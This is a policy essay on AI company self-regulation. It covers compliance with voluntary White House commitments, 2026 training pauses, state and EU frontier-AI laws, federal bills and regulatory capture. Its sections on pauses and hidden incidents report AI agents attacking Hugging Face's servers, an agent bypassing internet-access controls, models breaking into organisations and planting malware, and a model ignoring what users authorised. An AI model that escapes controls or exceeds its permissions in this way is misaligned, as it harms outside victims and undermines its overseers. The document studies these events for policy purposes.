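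The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists eight commitments. For example, the companies agreed to test models for dangerous capabilities with outside help and to protect unreleased model weights from thieves. The commitments carried no penalties for breaking them, and the companies intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

Wang, Huang and colleagues checked all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper presented at a 2025 conference on AI ethics. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each question if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 supported a yes. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 answers. They agreed on 76%, and the whole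 team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The four frontier developers in the study averaged 77%, so the low overall average is mostly due to companies that are not at the frontier.

Companies scored worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three requirements. Only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider-threat programme. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

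By contrast, all 16 companies published what their models could do, which is also a form of advertising. That fits the prediction that companies keep the promises that cost them least. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because companies that made no such models got the points automatically.

The study measured what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, though it may have good reason for silence, since details of its defences could help a thief. It is also possible to get full marks by publishing an excellent policy and ignoring it. Some of the companies that scored zero on weight security develop few models of their own. The 17% therefore shows that the public had little means of telling whether companies had kept their promise, a year or more after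 most of them had made it, rather than that companies had left 83% of the work undone.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state precisely what evidence would count as success, and that companies report on their progress, for instance after six months. They also wanted commitments to suit each company's business. Without a baseline from before the commitments, nobody can say how much the companies would have done anyway.

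### Pauses and a shelved release in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work they had wanted to do. This is the best evidence against the pessimistic prediction from the payoff table.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Three days later, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

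OpenAI paused work again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run bypassed the controls on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

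| Decision | Trigger | Duration | Likely cost | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Later models | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's halted evaluations and training environments | Followed break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Slower testing and training | Anthropic |
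| OpenAI's September pause | An agent's escape from internet controls, or earlier probing of government sites | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Later models and less internal use | OpenAI |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | No new date in the September report | Sales from an October launch | The Wall Street Journal |

The cost of these decisions is hard to estimate. A company that pauses training can go on selling its existing models, so it loses time but keeps its current revenue. The August pause did not delay OpenAI much, because it began releasing Astra on 3 September. Shelving a finished model probably costs more, although customers who couldn't buy GPT-6.1 Astra could presumably still use its predecessor.

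The evidence that the companies paused comes mainly from the companies themselves. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published reports on the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders have examined what went wrong. But confirming a pause would require a different kind of check, such as inspecting the records of which jobs ran on a company's computers.

All three interruptions to training followed incidents, as the payoff account predicts. A company that has just attacked a stranger's servers expects a second accident to hurt it far more than the first, so h rises and caution becomes worthwhile. This kind of restraint might fade as people forget the incident. The shelved release is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the model had harmed any member of the public. But it did so only two months after the most embarrassing accident in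 its history.

These decisions also don't show that written promises bind companies, because in both cases the published framework was a poor guide to what the company did. Anthropic paused some of its training six months after dropping its pledge to pause. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without first updating its framework.

### How long the incidents stayed hidden

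The pauses were responses to accidents that the companies had detected, sometimes late.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; later in July, OpenAI's role |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | Late July | 30 July |
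| OpenAI's agent reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations' systems only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check its own records. The models took data from one organisation and left malicious software at another. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, blame a contractor who had put the test system online by mistake. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the break-ins went back to April. The earliest had therefore gone unnoticed for about three months, but Anthropic disclosed the break-ins within about ten days of finding them.

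Most of that delay came before detection. A law requiring companies to report incidents would not have shortened it, because companies can't report a break-in they don't know about. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported a fourth case, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

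Freedman and Hadfield, who both campaign for independent verification of AI companies, argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. This is slightly overstated, because a victim can expose an incident without the developer's help, as Hugging Face showed. But the victim has to notice the attack, and someone has to be able to trace it to its source.

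Their argument is stronger for problems with no outside victim, such as a failed safety test or a warning that managers ignored. Differences in detection and reporting also make companies hard to compare. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents, detects eight and reports all eight, while another has 20, detects five and reports two. The public would see eight incidents at the first company and two at the second, and might conclude that the second was four times safer. If customers and investors then punished the first company, both companies would have a reason to look less closely for incidents and report fewer of them.

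The public evidence of restraint is also selective. Companies have good reason to publicise a pause that makes them look responsible, and much less reason to mention a safeguard they skipped. They may also have cancelled dangerous projects without telling anyone, perhaps to avoid giving competitors ideas. The public list of pauses and incidents can therefore show that companies sometimes choose safety over speed and sometimes don't, but not how often they choose safety.

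### The promise of evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

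Amodei's division between the steps fits the payoff table. A company can let in an evaluator on its own because this takes staff time and gives up some secrecy but doesn't drive customers to a rival. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to rivals, and Anthropic did not offer to do that. Evaluators could also make a joint slowdown more feasible later, because each company would have less reason to drop its safeguards if it could trust an outsider's report that the others were keeping theirs.

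The September statements show only that the two companies made the promise, not that any evaluator had started work by December. To check, an outsider would need to know who the evaluators were, what they could see, and whether they could publish criticism without the company's permission.

Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports are one example of such terms. Reviewers receive a report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish their concerns, including about Anthropic's conduct. When Anthropic adopted these rules in February, it was running trials of the process but said that its models did not yet require outside review. Anthropic also chooses the reviewers, and an evaluator whom the company picks and can replace does not amount to external oversight, even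 though it may find a great deal.

### The White House accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a safety agreement. News reports called it either the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" or the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that Trump posted the agreement on his social media platform and that the agreement itself carries the second title.

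The two-page document, half of it signatures, asks each company for four layers of controls. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in areas such as cyber attack and biological weapons. It must also ensure that they do not break into other systems, a provision that plainly reflects the summer's incidents. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too. Fourth, an independent committee of directors receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

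This is close to the three lines of defence that Schuett recommended, with an outside auditor added. It requires more change at Meta and xAI than at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had board committees for safety. It also commits all five leading American developers to the same promise, which the 2023 commitments did not. In the payoff table, a shared promise helps because each company has less reason to fear that its rivals are saving money by skipping these safeguards.

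But the accord does little to change companies' incentives. It creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. A company that abandoned the accord would suffer bad publicity and might make Congress more likely to act, but these consequences are less predictable than a fine.

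The two White House agreements also differ on future legislation. In 2023 the Biden administration called the commitments a first step and said new laws would be necessary. The 2026 document says only that "it may make sense" to write the measures into law over time, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

The outside auditor's task is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". That could expose a company that ignores its own rules, which would be an improvement on the 2023 commitments. But the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If it concludes that a control has become too expensive, it can replace it with a weaker one, and the auditor would then check whether the weaker one works as intended.

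## What present law takes out of the company's hands

California was the first American state to turn some of developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. Its law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) takes effect in two stages, in 2027 and 2028. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

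The state laws mainly limit what a developer can keep secret, and they still let it decide alone whether to release a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for these models, has been able to restrict a model's availability in Europe.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same | Same | General-purpose models, with extra duties normally above 10^25 operations |
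| Companies with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Any company supplying such a model in the EU |
| Disclosure | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Same | Technical documents for regulators; summary of training data |
| Risk reduction | Follow its own framework | Same | Same | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | Without undue delay |
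| Independent audit | None | None | Every year | No yearly audit, but the Commission can evaluate models |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Main enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
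| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws are close copies of one another. All three define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyber attack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

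### What a developer must disclose

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish its safety framework. Whenever it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators were involved. It can publish this report on the day of the release, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand.

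The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can no longer legally claim to have followed its framework when it knows it hasn't.

The duty to report accidents is narrow, because a "critical safety incident" mostly means death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they caused no known deaths or injuries and no reported damage near $1 billion, so the attack would count only under the last part of the definition. That part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to bring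 out the deception. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability, not deception, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether their escape qualified.

If California law required OpenAI to report the attack, the deadline was 4 August, 15 days after the company traced the attack to its own agents. If New York's RAISE Act had been in force, its 72-hour limit would have required a report by 23 July. Under both laws, the reporting period starts only when the company knows enough to report.

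OpenAI reported the attack to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. As the title suggests, though, it is uncertain how much the European law requires, because the Act mainly concerns models that companies supply to the European market, and this accident happened in an internal test.

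### Whether a developer must reduce the risk

None of the state laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. A developer writes its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. This is a real change from the voluntary commitments of 2023, but the developer can still rewrite the framework. California gives it 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so a developer could loosen a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the change and its justification on 31 March.

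It may also be hard to tell whether a company has complied. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check, so the Attorney General would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The group also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

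The penalties are small for companies of this size. In the earlier example of two competing developers, keeping a safeguard became worthwhile only with a fine of more than $2 billion. At $1 million per violation, California would have to prove more than 2,000 violations to reach that amount. The European maximum is much closer, since a company with $70 billion in turnover could be fined $2.1 billion. Under the state laws, only large developers face these penalties. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report a critical incident, but the law sets no fine for failing to report it.

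The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to health, safety or society. A common criticism is that it doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. Suppose one developer's filter blocks 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon and another's blocks 99.9%. Both have reduced the risk, but the Act doesn't specify whether either figure is sufficient.

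Defenders reply that the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills the gap with procedures. A developer that signs it must decide in advance which risks it would accept, test its model against those criteria, and go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also send the AI Office its framework and a report on the model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

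The reply is only partly convincing, because the developer still proposes the limit. The procedures make it state and defend that limit, which would expose an absurdly low one, but the developers with the 95% and 99.9% filters could both complete every step. If the Commission thought 95% was too low, it would have to win that argument case by case, perhaps against a company that knows far more about the model. A fixed number would be easier to enforce, but nobody yet knows the right number, or whether a filter that blocks 99.9% of test requests would do as well against a determined attacker.

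### Auditors and whistleblowers

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

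The company chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a bill that the state senate passed, forbids the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars any payment that depends on the audit's result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The state also receives only the redacted report.

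The auditor checks compliance with the law's framework rules. A developer that follows a weak framework could therefore pass, as it could under the White House accord. The audit would be more useful against a company that skips a test it promised to run. At present, the public would probably learn of a skipped test only if an insider reported it.

California protects some employees who report safety problems. If an engineer responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents discovers that her company skipped a safety test, she can tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, and the company may not punish her for it. If it fires her and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A large developer must also let such employees report problems anonymously, update them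 every month on its response, and share the reports with its directors every quarter.

A salesperson who discovered the same thing would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The special protection also doesn't cover a leak to a journalist. Illinois has similar rules. So does Connecticut, where the ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini. New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections.

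### Who can stop a release

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the law gives officials no power to reject it because a model is dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar rule.

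The European Commission has much stronger power under the AI Act. It can demand access to a model for its own evaluation. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. In the terms used here, this power is a release veto, although the developer can release the model without prior approval.

The veto covers only the European market, so a developer could still sell the model everywhere else. Europeans would lose the benefits, but a criminal in another country could still use the model to attack a European hospital. The Commission also has no comparable control over a training run in Texas. Release is therefore the only one of the six decisions that a European official can clearly reverse.

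The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect by December 2026, so neither state could have enforced its law. No fine under California's law and no European order against a frontier model appears to have become public. The American government's order to Anthropic in June was not based on a law written for frontier AI.

### The stronger law that California rejected

California's legislature passed a much tougher bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to have the ability to fully shut down a model before they started training it. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

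The Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model whose training used $1 billion of computing power, a first violation could have cost $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. The bill also required annual independent audits. Developers would still have decided first whether to release each model, but a court could have overruled them.

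Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, had criticised an earlier version because, to certify a model as safe, a developer would have had to predict its abilities before training it.

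ITIF's objection is serious, since developers are often surprised by what a new model can do. Newsom's objection about size is harder to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later and which also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. He could answer that a badly drawn threshold does less damage when it triggers paperwork than when it triggers large penalties, but that would mean his real disagreement was with the strength of the duties.

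After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) staff described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations that was "much narrower than its predecessor". New York also narrowed its bill. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks (LawAI), and required annual independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). New York replaced that text before it took effect, and the new version contains none of these provisions.

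CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals generally failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did became law. SB 53 states that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so it mainly affects developers that lag behind the others or are tempted to stop publishing.

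### Proposals for the next Congress

No federal law yet requires developers to have safety frameworks or audits. Several members of Congress want to go further than the states, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes most of the main proposals. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

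| Proposal | Sponsors | Decisions affected | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte, a Republican, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties | Training, internal deployment and release | Commerce Secretary, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, a Democrat | Whether a system keeps running | Homeland Security Secretary, when it causes certain catastrophic incidents |
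| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat | Release | Energy Department, before release |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Two legislators, one from each party | Choice of auditor | Auditors licensed by the federal government |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Greg Casar, a Democrat | Training and release | Congress, through a ban and a pause until a new agency exists |

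The FRONTIER Act would take the most control from companies, though it would ban nothing outright. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and it would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. Such an order could have stopped OpenAI's test in July, but only if the Secretary had known about warning signs such as the server crash.

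Lieu's bill would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to shut down their AI systems. It would apply after something had gone badly wrong, so it takes less discretion away from a careful company. It would do little about a model whose weights the developer has published.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to how the Food and Drug Administration handles new drugs. Developers would have to give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before deploying it. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), written from a libertarian viewpoint, claims that the department could then nationalise a technology it judged too dangerous, and that this would discourage anyone from advancing the frontier. That objection applies to nationalisation but is much weaker against review before release, which drug companies have worked under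 for decades.

The draft Great American AI Act leaves more to private bodies. According to DLA Piper (2026), the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. A company would still hire its auditor, but only from those the government had licensed. Wiener, who won a seat in Congress in November, also wants independent verification of safety standards, with fines for companies that fail to meet them.

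Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Their bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to accelerate AI research and to break into secured systems. Depending on how the final text combined these criteria, the ban might cover models that companies already have, making it much broader than its name suggests.

### Federal law and the states

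A federal law could also reduce outside control if it cancelled state laws, which is called preemption, and put little in their place. Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* recounts that the Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to remove a provision that would have blocked state AI laws. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* adds that a second attempt failed when its supporters withdrew it from a defence bill. President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws, though an executive order cannot repeal them, and in March 2026 the White House again urged Congress to override them. As of July, Wilson Sonsini had found no federal challenge to the California or New York laws. It thought the Illinois law might be more exposed to a challenge because of its audits.

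Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't sensibly follow 50 different sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said on a panel in December that the burden would fall hardest on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This worry is reasonable for AI rules in general but weak for these three laws, because their fullest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and their definitions are nearly identical. A developer that reported every incident within 72 hours and hired an auditor that met Illinois's rules would cover most of the differences between them.

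Thierer makes a better argument in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, where he told Congress that California and New York should not set AI policy for the whole country. A company is unlikely to build a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state could in effect decide for everyone. People in Ohio don't vote in California, just as they don't vote for OpenAI's chief executive. They are still somewhat better off with California's SB 53, because they can read the documents it makes companies publish.

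Opponents may still want a federal role. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he opposed a clause in the proposed Frontier AI Act, probably Obernolte's bill, that would override state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Alan Butler, a privacy advocate, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, with ordinary legal rules settling any direct conflict.

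State laws already allow for a federal standard. California and New York can accept compliance with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own. Illinois can do so only if the federal standard also requires risk assessments and independent audits comparable to its own. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had not agreed whether federal rules should override state rules.

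## Whether AI companies would capture their regulator

By October 2026, members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI, according to a count cited in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Any agency that one of these bills created would deal with the same few companies for years. Sceptics of regulation expect the agency to end up serving those companies, which would leave the public no safer and possibly worse off.

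### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

The economist George Stigler gave this worry its standard form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He described state power as a potential resource or threat to every industry, and argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists have linked the idea of "regulatory capture" to him ever since, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in the article.

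Stigler's mechanism depends on who has a reason to organise. Suppose a rule makes AI services more expensive, so that 300 million people each pay $1 more a year and three companies each collect an extra $100 million. A company could spend $5 million on lobbyists to keep the rule and still gain $95 million. A citizen who spent an afternoon opposing it would lose time worth more than the dollar at stake, and would do better to leave the opposition to others. Legislators therefore hear mostly from the companies. Stigler's own evidence came from occupational licensing, which lets members of a trade keep newcomers out, and from the weight limits that American states set for trucks.

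Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's account into a formal model in which the costs of using the political process limit how much the winning group can gain. In the example, a politician who let the companies take $50 from every citizen would start to lose votes, so the companies would probably have to settle for less.

Catastrophic risk fits Stigler's account well. A one-in-a-million chance of dying is as easy to ignore as the loss of a dollar, even if everyone faces the same chance. After an accident, the public is as attentive as the industry for a while, but the companies are still involved after the public loses interest.

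### Four routes to influence

The best early evidence on AI comes from interviews. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, mostly American. None worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. Each saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and picked the ones that mattered most in AI.

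| Kind of influence | What it involves | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence over researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Choosing what officials find out | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
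| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The counts show in how many interviews each kind of influence came up, not how well it works. The sample was small and partly recruited through the researchers' contacts, and the interviews took place before any state had a law on frontier models.

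Lobbying has grown a great deal since then. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each set a company record for lobbying spending between July and September 2026. POGO puts their combined spending at $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, which add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to differences in how the companies account for lobbying. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

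AI companies spend little on lobbying for their size. Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of the year, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which makes about $5.6 million over nine months. That is less than 0.01% of its annual revenue, which was running at $65 billion by August. Stigler's theory would predict this, because influence is cheap compared with what a rule can be worth. But the lobbying filings don't show what the money achieved, or even whether a company supported or opposed a particular clause, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

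A second route to capture is the revolving door, in which staff move between government and industry. Experts told Wei and colleagues about a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. In France, former senior official Cédric O co-founded the AI developer Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act that would have benefited the company. Even without a bribe, an official who hopes to earn several times her salary at a developer in two years has a reason not to antagonize it. The experts disagreed about how serious the problem already was, but some expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret.

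Banning such moves would also hurt the regulator, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. An agency could instead exclude new recruits from decisions about their former employers, as CAISI does with Paul Christiano and OpenAI.

Regulators will find it harder to avoid depending on the industry for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how officials who know they lack expertise turn to experts, who often work for dominant companies with a stake in the answer. University researchers are only a partial alternative. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of computer science faculty in one sample had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to move arguments onto technical details,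 and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the other side knows the numbers better and can always produce more.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a regulator can be captured through the information it receives even if no one is dishonest. If everyone an official talks to believes a certain test is adequate, she will probably come to believe it too.

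The last route is for a company to support a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself. Suppose every developer, whatever its size, must pay $20 million a year for audits and paperwork. A large developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and $5 million in profit would instead lose $15 million a year and have to close. If ten such start-ups closed, their customers would have $400 million a year to spend elsewhere. If the large developer won a quarter of that and kept 40% as profit, it would earn an extra $40 million a year, twice what the rule cost it.

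The result changes if the rule exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The start-ups then pay nothing and stay in business, and the large developer is $20 million worse off.

### The accusation that Anthropic wants to entrench itself

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

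Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the job. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) explains the charge as follows: Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would remove competition from start-ups and open models. Sacks predicted that models would queue for approval while Chinese developers carried on. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training cost, or applied only to the most capable models.

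Much of the argument has been about motives. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their worries, and called Sacks's claim convenient for some of Anthropic's competitors. *Reverse regulatory capture* names this tactic, in which an industry complains of capture to avoid regulation. Sacks, an investor, has interests of his own. But the contents of the rules are better evidence than anyone's sincerity, because an executive who truly fears a catastrophe can still propose a rule that ruins his competitors.

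The evidence on start-ups favours Anthropic. In September 2025 the company endorsed California's SB 53, whose revenue threshold would exempt all ten start-ups in the example from the law's fullest duties. One expert told Wei and colleagues that worries about barriers to entry don't apply to billion-dollar training runs, because the price of computing already keeps small companies out.

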